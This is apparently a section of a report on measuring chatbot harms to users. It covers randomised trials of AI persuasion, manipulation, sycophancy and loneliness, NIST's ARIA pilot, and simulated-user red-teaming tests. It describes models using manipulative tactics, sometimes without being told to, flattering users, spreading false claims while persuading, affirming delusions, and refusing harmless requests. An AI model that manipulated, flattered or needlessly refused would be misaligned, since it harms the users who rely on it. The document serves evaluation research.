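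Security programmes do not always cover attempts to talk chatbots out of their rules. SecurityWeek reports that Google excluded these attacks from the AI programme in which it pays outsiders for finding security flaws, because it considers them "content-related issues" that need a different process. Google still encourages people to report them. The exclusion concerns which reports Google pays for, so it is weak evidence against treating these attacks as a security problem, but it means a company could have an active security programme that largely ignores this risk.

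The security view mostly holds when a user deliberately seeks forbidden content, because the attacker, the rule and the failure are all identifiable and the main defences are technical. The Wharton studies give a reason to test plain-language persuasion as well as the more technical attacks that security researchers usually study.

This view fits the patient in *MedPRESS* less well, because he isn't attacking anything. He wants the chatbot to agree with him, and he is the one who suffers if it does. Closing his account would not help him, and a content filter might miss the failure, because the unsafe reply can be as short as agreeing that he can wait another week to see a doctor. A developer could still train the model to hold its position, but an assessor would have to judge the result by whether the patient got the advice he needed.

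Security tests can also reward a chatbot for turning away people who have good reason to ask. The MLCommons score is the percentage of replies that do not violate its rules, so a model that refused every request would score 100%. Tests can measure needless refusals too. *Alignment Is Local* (2026), which tested AI agents with a guardrail in place, also gave them harmless requests and found that the agents refused at most 2.2% of these.

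## Experiments that measure what chatbots do to the people who use them

People change their minds and feel more or less lonely for many reasons besides chatbots, so a study of what a chatbot does to its users needs a comparison group of similar people who did something else. If researchers assign people to the groups at random, the groups will be alike on average, and any large difference between them afterwards probably comes from what they did in the study. Several teams have run such trials, some with tens of thousands of people. The results leave little doubt that chatbots can change what people believe and sometimes what they do. It is harder to tell when the change is harmful, and the answer often depends on what the comparison group was doing.

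### Google DeepMind's manipulation study

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. They count persuasion as manipulation whenever it bypasses a person's ability to reason, whether or not the person ends up worse off. Rational persuasion instead gives people evidence they can examine for themselves.

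Each participant did a task in one of three domains. In public policy, they considered a national issue such as police use of live facial recognition. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. In health, they compared two food supplements, one more effective and the other with fewer side effects. They gave their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the subject, and then rated it again.

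About a third of the participants learned from flip cards that favoured one side. The others chatted for at least five exchanges with Gemini, which the researchers had given a hidden goal of winning them over to one side. For half of this group, the researchers also told Gemini to use particular manipulative tactics (explicit steering). For the other half, they specified no tactics and told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation (non-explicit steering).

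Efficacy is how much the conversation changed people's beliefs or behaviour, compared with the cards. To measure behaviour, the researchers asked participants first to commit in principle, for example by signing a petition, and then to give up money from their bonus payment. Participants could donate it to a campaign group, invest it in their chosen strategy or spend it on a trial of the supplement. The groups, funds and supplements were fictitious, but participants learned this only at the end.

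The percentages below come from the study's participant counts. "Changed sides" covers only people who began on the side that the cards or the chatbot argued against.

| Domain and outcome | Flip cards | Gemini, not told to manipulate | Gemini, told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Public policy: donated money | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
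| Finance: invested bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Akbulut and colleagues report these effects as odds ratios, which divide the odds of an outcome with the chatbot by the odds with the cards. Under explicit steering, the ratios for changing sides were 2.10 in public policy, 3.44 in finance and 1.42 in health. The largest ratio in the study, 4.76, was for finance participants becoming much more committed to the fund they already preferred. The effect on money was smaller and statistically significant only in finance.

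The cards were one-sided, so the ratios measure what a conversation adds to one-sided reading. This makes the domains hard to compare. Nearly half of the people who read the health cards changed sides, which left the chatbot less to add, perhaps because the researchers had written those cards as reviews by other users. Participants also found the health chatbot repetitive and not very helpful, and Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's built-in caution about health may have made it dull.

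Propensity is how often the model uses manipulative tactics, whether or not they work. The researchers had another language model search the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency and pressure to conform. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering. The lower figure may matter more in practice, since it suggests that a chatbot given a sales target by a company could sometimes manipulate people without being told to.

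Manipulating more did not reliably make the model more persuasive. In public policy, more than three times as many manipulative replies made no significant difference to any of the four outcomes. Across all three domains, the instruction to manipulate made a significant difference in three of twelve comparisons, two of them in health. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change in belief, while attacking an out-group and casting doubt on other sources of information were correlated with more. These correlations don't establish cause, because the model may have appealed to fear mainly with people who were already resisting.

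Researchers have not yet established how a chatbot's manipulative behaviour relates to its effect on people, which is a problem for anyone hoping to use the quick static tests that Ibrahim and colleagues proposed. A committee could still limit manipulative tactics on the ground that they are wrong even when they fail, and Akbulut and colleagues do count a failed attempt as a harm. But that would be a rule of conduct, and a low score would be weak evidence of how easily the chatbot could change a user's mind.

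The count of tactics is also less reliable than it looks, because the automated judge was 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% accurate on a harder set. When experts reviewed a small sample of the hard cases, their agreement with the judge was 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two laboratories using different judges could easily give the same chatbot different scores.

Efficacy has a different weakness because it counts every change of mind, including those caused by good arguments. The researchers therefore call their measure "persuasive efficacy" rather than manipulative efficacy. Telling the model to manipulate made so little difference in the policy task that most of the model's effect there may have been ordinary persuasion.

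Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. For example, they were more likely to commit money in the policy and health tasks, although their existing beliefs strengthened less. The comparisons combine people who read cards with those who used the chatbot, so the differences may partly reflect how people in each country treat surveys and bonuses. Even so, a committee couldn't assume that a result from the UK would hold in India.

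### Political persuasion

The largest trials of chatbot persuasion come from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and several universities. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports a study in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The control group had no persuasive conversation.

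On a 100-point scale of agreement, the average conversation moved people 9.4 points towards the model's position. It moved those who initially disagreed 15.2 points. Conversations with two of the models were 41% and 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, so a test that scored only one message would have understated the effect. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

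The most effective technique was to give people a lot of information. Models told to focus on facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the conversation to the person's views and background, which many people fear most, added less than one point.

But much of the information was wrong. In one comparison, fact-checking rated 62% of a GPT-4o model's claims as accurate when it focused on information, and 78% when it used other techniques. Telling a model to fabricate information did not make it more persuasive, so the errors look more like a side effect of making so many claims than the reason people changed their minds.

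None of the eight tactics in Google DeepMind's list covers persuading people with a large number of claims, some of them false. A chatbot could win an argument by making two dozen claims, a third of them false, and still have a propensity score of zero. For political topics, checking the accuracy of a chatbot's claims would probably protect users better than counting its appeals to fear, and assessors would agree more easily on the results.

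The participants were paid volunteers, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have long, fact-heavy political arguments with a chatbot. The models date from May 2025 or earlier, but the effect persists with newer ones.

A follow-up study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with people who argue well professionally or competitively. The 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, helped choose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with a neutral chat, and the AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

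Speed seems to explain most of that lead. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and began almost immediately, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. A limit on the length and speed of replies is one of the few safeguards here that an assessor could easily check. But it would make the chatbot much less useful for nearly everything else, so it would make sense only for narrow uses such as election campaigning.

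The AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children, though the canvassers could communicate only by text. The result shows that AI persuasion can get people to give money, but few people would consider a donation to a children's charity harmful.

### Sycophantic advice and the counterfactual objection

Flattery may be a more everyday problem than political argument. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either approved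 or disapproved of their actions.

After the live chat, people who had talked to the approving chatbot rated themselves 1.04 points more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, at 1.5 to 2 points for being in the right and 1 to 1.5 points for willingness to repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those who got approving advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who got disapproving advice.

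In one experiment, the researchers told some participants that the advice came from an AI and others that it came from a person. People trusted the AI less, but its approval affected their judgement just as much, so a notice that the user is talking to a machine would probably not reduce this effect. Participants also rated the approving replies as better and were 13% more likely to say they would return. A company that relied on user ratings to choose between two versions of its chatbot could therefore choose the more sycophantic one.

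Ben Tappin, a researcher at the London School of Economics and a co-author of both persuasion studies, objects in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* to calling this evidence of harm. He points out that the experiments compare one chatbot with another. In one of them, the researchers instructed the disapproving chatbot to regard the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Someone who has quarrelled with a colleague would not normally consult such a chatbot. They might talk to a spouse or a friend, who could well take their side more firmly than any chatbot.

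Tappin argues that the same chatbot can look harmful or helpful depending on the counterfactual, which is what a study assumes people would otherwise have done. Cheng and colleagues' most quoted figure, that AI models affirm users' actions 49% more often than humans do, has the same limitation because the humans were mostly strangers on Reddit and advice columnists.

The objection is correct about claims concerning society. Because these experiments compare versions of a chatbot, they cannot show whether chatbots have made people worse at apologising. The objection matters less for a safety standard, because developers choose between versions and need to know how they compare. Car safety standards similarly assess cars without comparing driving with taking the bus.

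But the other version has to be one a company might release, and no company would sell an adviser that condemns its customers. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval. The 1.04-point gap could come from flattery making people surer of themselves, from criticism making them less sure, or from both. Comparing an ordinary chatbot with one trained to ask about the other person's side would be more useful to a committee.

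The other studies answer the objection to different degrees. Google DeepMind used flip cards as the comparison rather than another chatbot, but people don't normally choose a pension fund by reading a deliberately one-sided set of cards. The 2025 persuasion study used no persuasive conversation as the comparison, which is fair for voters whom no campaign would otherwise reach. Other voters would have seen an advertisement, and Tappin says the evidence is mixed on whether chatbots persuade people better than video ads. The donation experiment answers the objection better, because a charity that didn't use AI might well hire canvassers.

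### Chatbots and loneliness

Studies of loneliness illustrate Tappin's point best, because they disagree about whether chatbots reduce or increase it. In one experiment that Tappin describes, De Freitas and colleagues had people spend 15 minutes talking to GPT-3, talking to an anonymous stranger online, watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts. Loneliness fell by about the same amount in people who talked to GPT-3 or a stranger, and did not fall in the other two groups. The chatbot's apparent benefit therefore depends on which group it is compared with, and the experiment did not include a group who spent the evening with friends.

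*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. The chatbot had no detectable overall effect on loneliness or on people's relationships. A simple comparison between two groups totaling 183 people can reliably detect only a fairly large effect, of about 0.4 standard deviations, so the trial could have missed a smaller one.

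Researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran a longer, four-week randomised trial of chatbot use (Fang and colleagues, 2025). In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that trials which introduce people to AI can show its effects only on new adopters. Someone who has used a chatbot for two years may have stopped asking their friends for help, and a month-long trial with new users would miss that.

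Between May and July 2026, Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and people who kept to the full two weeks earned an extra $80. The control group's single day without AI was meant to make dropout rates more similar between the two groups and to stop participants from guessing which answers the researchers wanted.

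Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the control group, a small effect. Two weeks after the trial ended, the difference was 0.16. People who gave up AI also met more people in person and felt they had more social support. Their mood, general wellbeing and time spent working did not change significantly.

Of the trials described here, this one comes closest to answering Tappin, because participants did whatever they would actually do without AI. But they all knew which group they were in, and all had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, which a person who depended on it might refuse. In the two-week group, 86% completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the control group, although the estimates were similar when the researchers adjusted for this. Going without a chatbot for two weeks while everyone else still has one is also different from living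 in a world where chatbots never became popular.

The most surprising finding is that 84% of these people used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and only 3.2% of the topics in their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. In their written answers, some participants said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would normally have asked an AI. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe instead of ringing his mother loses a conversation with her, even if the recipe is perfect.

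No test of the chatbot's replies could detect that loss, however many turns it covered, because nothing is wrong with the replies. The effect was larger for people who had held an account longer, but it was unrelated to how much time they spent with AI each day, so the trial does not support a daily time limit. Zhao and colleagues would like developers to design assistants that encourage contact between people. This is a reasonable aim, but it would be hard to write as a requirement, and a chatbot that answered every request by suggesting that the user contact someone would soon lose its users.

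### What a standard could take from these trials

Trials can provide evidence of how chatbots affect their users, along with tested measures that others can reuse. King (2026) explains in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that Google has released all the materials needed to repeat its experiments and uses such tests in its own safety framework. A standards committee could adopt a published method like this and specify the task, the comparison group and the minimum number of participants.

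Setting a pass mark would be harder. None of these studies establishes how much persuasion is too much, and a chatbot that talks people out of a reckless investment could get the same score as one that talks them into it. A standard could avoid the problem by comparing versions, for example by requiring a developer to show that a new release does not leave users significantly more convinced of false claims than the previous one did. That wouldn't prove that either version is safe, but two laboratories could run the same test and expect to agree.

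Experiments are mostly too small to detect rare harms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an OpenAI estimate that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week, or 150,000 per 100 million, show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. A group of 625 users would include about one such person on average, and there is a 39% chance that it would include none. A trial would need roughly 15,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the rate to 0.30%. Suicides and psychotic episodes are presumably much rarer than heightened attachment, so evidence about them has to come from records of actual use and from individual cases.

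Long-term effects are almost as difficult to study. None of these trials kept people on or off a chatbot for more than four weeks, and Zhao and colleagues lost a fifth of their participants in three weeks. Over a year, so many people might drop out or ignore their group's instructions that comparing the groups would mean little.

Zhao and colleagues paid participants at most about $40,000 in total for one trial, which is trivial for a large developer but not for a small one. The time required could be a bigger problem than the money for a company that updates its model every month, because each participant spent five weeks in the study.

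Results from one setting do not carry over to another, so each combination of domain and country needs its own experiment. Google DeepMind needed nine experiments, with about 1,100 people in each, to cover three domains in three countries. A committee that wanted ten domains tested in each of the EU's 27 member states would need 270 experiments and about 300,000 participants for every model. It would have to choose a few combinations, and it would be sensible to choose those where people could be harmed most. Akbulut and colleagues name mental health, companionship and romance as areas for future study, so their method has not yet been tried on the uses that led to the lawsuit over Sewell Seltzer's death.

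## Tests that compare scripted prompts, simulated users and real people

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so developers have good reason to ask how much they could learn from two cheaper kinds of test. In a scripted test, a program sends the chatbot messages written in advance. In a test with simulated users, a second language model plays the user and responds to whatever the chatbot writes. The surest way to find out what these tests miss is to run them on chatbots that people are also testing, as both NIST and a team led from the University of Oxford have done. The tests without people missed serious failures, but in one case a script made a chatbot look worse than it did when people used it.

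The main advantage of scripted prompts is that they can cover many models, risks and attacks. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 22 models on 94 kinds of risk, including manipulation, and tried five methods of attack. Testing on that scale with volunteers would be too expensive. The attacks substantially changed the models' safety rankings, much as Cisco's rankings changed between single prompts and conversations.

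### NIST's ARIA pilot

NIST's report *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, November 2025) describes a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications for testing at three levels. In model testing, the application received a short, fixed list of prompts. In red teaming, people tried to make it break its rules. In field testing, people used it for an everyday purpose for as long as they liked, then filled in a questionnaire.

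The tasks were deliberately harmless, but each stood in for a more serious risk. In TV Spoilers, an application had to discuss a series without revealing anything beyond the episode the user had reached. Meal Planner applications had to respect diets and allergies, and Pathfinder applications had to give accurate travel advice. Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues (2024) explain in *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* that protecting plot twists represents protecting dangerous information, such as details of biological materials. Someone seeking a weapon will presumably try harder than a volunteer seeking spoilers, so the results are more useful for comparing test methods than for judging the more serious risks.

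An application violated its guardrail if it either released something it should have withheld or withheld something the user was allowed to know. A chatbot that refused every request would therefore do badly on this test but get full marks on the MLCommons security benchmark.

Seven annotators labelled 508 dialogues from the pilot. NIST (2025) published example scores for three applications, each on a different task. The scores run from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning more risk.

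| Application and task | Model testing (scripted prompts) | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: Pathfinder | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| B: TV Spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| C: Meal Planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

NIST warns that comparisons between the applications are not meaningful, so only the figures within a row are worth comparing. Scripted prompts gave the lowest score for both Pathfinder and TV Spoilers, so testing with scripts alone would have made those two applications look safer than the tests with people suggested. For Meal Planner, scripted prompts gave by far the highest score.

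The prompts probably explain the Meal Planner result. All eight concern hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July. Different prompts ask for a version that suits a vegetarian, costs under $50, feeds eight people, allows for nut allergies, suits a coeliac patient, or is "the more raw, the better". Someone planning their own dinner might have one or two such requirements. The five Pathfinder prompts are ordinary questions about a weekend trip from Gaithersburg to Baltimore. An application with accurate information about Baltimore could pass them all and still invent landmarks in another city, such as Lisbon.

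How strict a scripted test is, and so how a chatbot scores on it, depends on a handful of choices made by the person who wrote the script. Readers of the score never see those choices, and a committee that relied on scripted tests would have to put a lot of effort into choosing the scripts.

### How the ARIA scores are built

NIST calls its measure the Contextual Robustness Index. Its lowest level consists of answers to individual questions, converted to the 0–10 scale. Some answers come from annotators who read the dialogues and others from the people who held them. The published figures fit a simple scheme for combining these answers, which Pathfinder illustrates.

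The application, Pathfinder, has an overall score of 2.88, the highest of its scores at the three levels of testing. In model testing it scored 0.72, the average of its scores on five questions about risk and usefulness that annotators answered (0, 0, 3.00, 0 and 0.62). In red teaming it scored 2.88, the midpoint between the average of the annotators' answers (3.52) and the average of the red teamers' own answers (2.24). In field testing it scored 2.36, the midpoint between the average of the annotators' answers (3.06) and the median of the testers' answers (1.67).

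Taking the highest level is cautious, and it allows any of the three kinds of test to determine an application's overall score. Red teaming determined the score for Pathfinder, field testing for TV Spoilers and scripted prompts for Meal Planner. But it also means that eight prompts about a barbecue determined Meal Planner's score of 6.30, regardless of what people found when they used the application.

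The questions also differ across the three levels. Scripted prompts have no user who could fill in a questionnaire, while annotators answered extra questions about the dialogues with real people. Some of these questions barely distinguish the applications. On one about content quality, the field-testing scores were 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42.

A fairer comparison uses only the five annotator questions that all three levels share. On those questions, red teaming scores 3.04 for Pathfinder, 3.74 for TV Spoilers and 3.41 for Meal Planner, while field testing scores 2.13, 2.88 and 2.84. Scripted prompts still give the lowest score for two applications and the highest for the third, but the highest score for TV Spoilers now comes from red teaming instead of field testing.

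The difference comes largely from the testers' questionnaires. People who used the TV Spoilers application gave it a risk score of 0 for revealing spoilers, and 5 for being unhelpful, incomplete and unsatisfying. The chatbot apparently withheld spoilers but was only moderately useful. Field testing found a problem that the scripts had missed, but a reader who saw only the 4.29 figure might think the chatbot had failed on safety.

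The questionnaire also asked whether people trusted the application, whether they felt they could rely on it, and how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip. These questions are the most relevant to interaction risk, but the published scores use none of them. NIST chose to measure validity and reliability, or roughly whether the application did its job. Another committee could build a score for over-reliance from the same questionnaire.

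Judging the dialogues was hard even with such simple tasks. In one set of 741 annotations, the annotators could not tell whether a guardrail had been violated in 111 cases (15%). Disputes about manipulation or dependence would surely be harder to settle than those about plot spoilers.

Schwartz and colleagues describe ARIA as a way to develop measurement methods and state that it is "not a comparative model test". NIST did not design it for certification, and participants had to agree not to advertise their involvement or make claims about performance. NIST still lists the handling of measurement uncertainty as work in progress, and without it nobody can tell whether the difference between 2.36 and 2.88 is more than chance. The pilot also excluded anything that develops over weeks, because each application had to start every session in the same state.

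### Medical advice with and without the public

The clearest evidence that tests without people can mislead comes from medicine. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 1,298 people in the UK. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as one in which a young man develops a terrible headache on a night out. Participants had to name a condition that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from caring for themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

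When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, compared with 47.0% in the control group. The models alone were right about what to do next 56.3% of the time, while people using them were right less than 44.2% of the time, no better than the control group. A hospital that tested only the models could have bought a service that helped its patients no more than a search engine would.

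The loss happened in two places. GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% of its conversations, about 30 percentage points less often than the models did when given the whole scenario. Many people left out important details in their first message, as the man with kidney disease did when he asked about painkillers. About 30 more points were lost between the conversation and the person's final answer, because people did not pick out the right suggestion from those the chatbot had made.

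These two losses call for different tests. A transcript shows whether the chatbot mentioned the right condition, but not whether the user then settled on the wrong one. Scoring whole conversations would therefore have found about half the problem, and finding the rest required asking people what they had concluded.

Bean and colleagues then replaced the participants with simulated users, keeping the same scenarios and chatbots. The simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the people did, and their results did not predict where people would fail. A language model playing a patient processes the whole scenario and every word of the reply, while real people forget things, skim, get distracted or settle early on an explanation, such as a bad takeaway meal.

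The trial's participants were imagining their symptoms, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully, or less. The three models were already old when the results appeared, and a newer model that asked for the missing details could close part of the gap. It would be risky to assume that newer models have done so, because the older ones looked ready for the public after performing excellently on the scenarios.

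One trial on one subject cannot establish that simulated users always make chatbots look better, but this one does show that a convincing simulation can be inaccurate. To rely on simulated users, a developer would have to test them alongside real people at least once for each kind of use, and check that the two groups fail at similar rates and in the same places.

### How a test with simulated users works

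Some simulated users are meant to find the conversations in which a chatbot does the most harm, not to imitate a typical person. *MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) uses them to test chatbots that act as mental health counsellors.

The test starts from seven kinds of harm, including blaming the client, making the client dependent and gaslighting, which here means undermining the client's trust in their own perceptions. Each kind has four roles, depending on whether the chatbot or the client starts the harmful pattern and whether the chatbot contributes to it directly or indirectly. This gives 28 combinations, and the test searches for a failure in each.

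A search starts with one of 58 client profiles taken from a clinically curated set. Each profile describes a person's core beliefs and emotional habits. GPT-4o mini plays the client. It receives the profile, one of the 28 combinations and an instruction for drawing out that kind of harm, then talks to the chatbot for up to ten turns.

GPT-4o mini then rates the harm from 1 (completely safe) to 5 (severe), and any rating of 2 or more counts as a failure. If the conversation does not fail, the program uses GPT-4o mini's comments to revise the client's approach, perhaps by bringing up past failures or hopelessness, and tries again up to five times. It keeps the worst conversation for each combination so that the search isn't limited to the weaknesses that are easiest to find.

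All eight models failed in most searches, from 91.4% for MiniMax M2.5 to 99.7% for Gemma 4. On the first attempt alone, they failed 52.9% to 87.3% of the time. Revising the approach may have helped less than the increase suggests, because at MiniMax's first-attempt rate, five independent attempts with no revision between them would produce at least one failure 98% of the time.

When Lee and colleagues restricted the test to a single turn, the failure rate fell from 98.0% to 16.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 91.6% to 14.5% for Llama 3.1. This supports the earlier argument for testing whole conversations. It is stronger evidence than a count of failures by turn because the kinds of harm and the search method were the same in both tests.

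The failure rates do not estimate how often a real client would come to harm. The simulated client makes several attempts to provoke a failure, and a rating of 2, labelled "minimal concern", is enough to count as one. In one example rated 2, a client says that colleagues are deliberately leaving him out of meetings, and the counsellor sympathises but gently asks whether there might be another explanation. Many therapists would consider that a reasonable question. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused or redirected the client in 85.9% of cases and still had a failure rate of 97.0%.

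To check the judge, two experts independently read 100 of the conversations and decided whether each was harmful. They agreed with the judge 86.8% and 80.0% of the time, but they considered most of the conversations harmful, so a judge that flagged everything would also have agreed with them often. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.33 for one expert and 0.39 for the other, where 1 is perfect agreement.

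Based on the published figures, the judge flagged 5 of the 9 conversations that one expert considered harmless and 14 of the 23 that the other considered harmless. These numbers are small, but the judge appears to catch nearly all the harm that experts recognise while also raising a false alarm on more than half of the harmless conversations in this sample.

Changing the judge changed the results even more. Lee and colleagues had a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reassess the chatbots' replies. The two judges agreed on 41% to 62% of the replies, depending on the chatbot, and for five of the eight chatbots their agreement was statistically no different from chance. The researchers attribute this to differences in how the chatbots behave. With agreement this low, the method cannot yet be used to set a pass mark.

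A search like this could still be very useful to a developer because it produces actual conversations in which the chatbot did badly, and a clinician can read them and decide which matter. A standard could require the search and the review without setting a maximum failure rate. Cost would be an issue for some companies. Lee and colleagues left out the largest models because so many long conversations would have been expensive.

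*Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, from FAR.AI, avoids part of the problem by scoring only whether a model tries to persuade a second model, which plays the user. The simulated user therefore does not have to change its mind in a realistic way. It still has to be realistic enough to keep the conversation going, and the test cannot show whether an attempt would work on a person. Google DeepMind's manipulation study found that whether a model makes an attempt and whether the attempt works are quite different questions.

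### Scoring the whole dialogue

Even a long conversation is of limited use if the tester scores only the last reply. In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, an opinion article in *JMIR Mental Health*, Morrin (2026) proposes that mental health safety tests score the whole dialogue turn by turn. The tester would record when the chatbot first confirmed a delusion, whether it later corrected itself, when it first offered help and whether it kept offering.

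In outline, Psychosis-bench, one of the tests that the article describes, runs conversations of 12 turns, and an AI judge scores each reply on whether it grounds the user in reality, goes along with a delusion or amplifies it. The judge separately scores whether the reply enables harm, and counts the offers of help. A score based only on the last reply would be the same for two chatbots that both ended by advising the user to see a doctor, even if one first gave that advice on the second turn and the other only after ten turns of encouraging the delusion.

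Twelve turns is still short, because the harmful conversations that worry clinicians can run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks. Morrin suggests that testers occasionally hold a few very long conversations, or study real transcripts, to find out how well the short tests predict what happens in long ones. OpenAI ran a 40-turn test on suicide and self-harm and found a difference between two versions of GPT-5 that a five-turn test might have missed. The August 2025 version gave fewer desirable replies as the conversation grew longer, while the October version was more stable.

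The more ambitious part of the proposal is to assess the participants themselves, because people who write similar things can be in very different states of mind, and some of the patients at highest risk say the least. After a conversation, researchers could ask participants how certain they feel, whether they would consider evidence against their view and how strongly they want to continue, then follow up on their sleep and behaviour. Morrin also proposes that clinicians report suspected cases and, with patients' consent, link their chat transcripts to their health records.

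The proposal is a research agenda for testing whether turn-by-turn scores predict how people fare, which nobody has yet shown. Until someone does, a committee could reasonably require developers to report the scores by turn, since this takes little extra work once the conversation exists, but it would have no good basis for choosing a threshold.

The Elevate benchmark deals with a different harm, the drift of an aggrieved person towards political violence. Digital Public Square developed it with the Christchurch Call Foundation, which supports commitments that governments and technology companies made after the 2019 attack on two mosques in New Zealand. Most existing tests in this area examine whether chatbots help people plan an attack or produce propaganda. The foundation's tests of 11 chatbots look at an earlier stage, when a person's motivation is still forming. Jankowicz (2026) interviews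 Mackenzie Rice of the foundation about these tests in *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*

Elevate uses two types of difficult test case in which the user's motives are half-formed. In exploration scenarios, the simulated user seeks information, and the chatbot has to recognise when to decline or answer only in part. In expression scenarios, the user airs a grievance, and the chatbot has to avoid making it more extreme. A chatbot could easily pass many exploration scenarios by refusing to talk, but refusing could be a poor response to someone who is angry and has no one else to talk to.

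In *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, Windeler and Rice say they based the opening messages on research into real extremist material. A panel of experts, some of whom work with people leaving extremist movements, checked that the messages were realistic. A simulated user then continued the conversation, and judges scored it against criteria drawn up with governments, companies and civil society groups. Windeler and Rice planned to compare AI judges with human ones and treat the experts' verdicts as authoritative.

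A chatbot fails a conversation if most of the judges fail it. Rice told Jankowicz that the team did not require unanimity because people disagree about where the risk begins. Majority voting is sensible, but it treats a narrow majority the same as a unanimous verdict. Publishing the vote counts would let a committee start with the failures all the judges agreed on. The expert review also does not establish whether the simulated users respond as real ones would after the first message, which is where the medical simulations went wrong.

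Some researchers have people play the user instead of simulating one. In *Radicalisation in closed loops* (2026), a report from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism, analysts held 180 test conversations with ten systems and adapted their messages to the replies. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop* reports that the companion chatbot Nomi made concessions over ten exchanges about the supposed harm feminism does to men, and ended by saying, "I will no longer defend feminism." An analyst can follow up a hint that a program might miss. But these experts were pretending to hold the views they expressed, so the tests could measure the chatbots' replies but not any change in the person.

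Clinicians can also write the conversations. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that 50 licensed clinicians designed 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns for a suicide benchmark from the company Mpathic. Models generally handled explicit suicide risk better than ambiguous signs, and they did worse on eating disorders, where a user may present the problem as fitness or discipline. This kind of failure would be hard to find with a simulated user that states its difficulties plainly.

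A certificate for a consumer chatbot should rest on tests of the consumer product, whether the user is a script, a simulation or a real person. Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026), in *Online Harms AI Audit*, ran multi-turn tests with four chatbots and got different results from the versions available to developers than from the consumer products. Automated tests usually use the developer versions because that is much easier, but this can leave out filters, instructions and other parts of the system that the public encounters.

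### How many conversations are enough

A small test can easily miss a rare failure. If conversations are independent and each has a probability p of failure, the chance of seeing no failures in n of them is (1 − p)^n, the same formula used earlier for separate prompts. For small p, this chance is 5% when p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A tester who sees no failures in n conversations can therefore be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n.

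Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 conversations with no failures. The 300 role plays in Mpathic's benchmark could at best rule out a rate above 1%. ARIA's 508 dialogues average about 73 per application across all three levels, so even if none had failed, an application could still have had a failure rate of 4%. Even a rate of 1 in 1,000 could mean a thousand failures a day for a chatbot that holds a million conversations daily.

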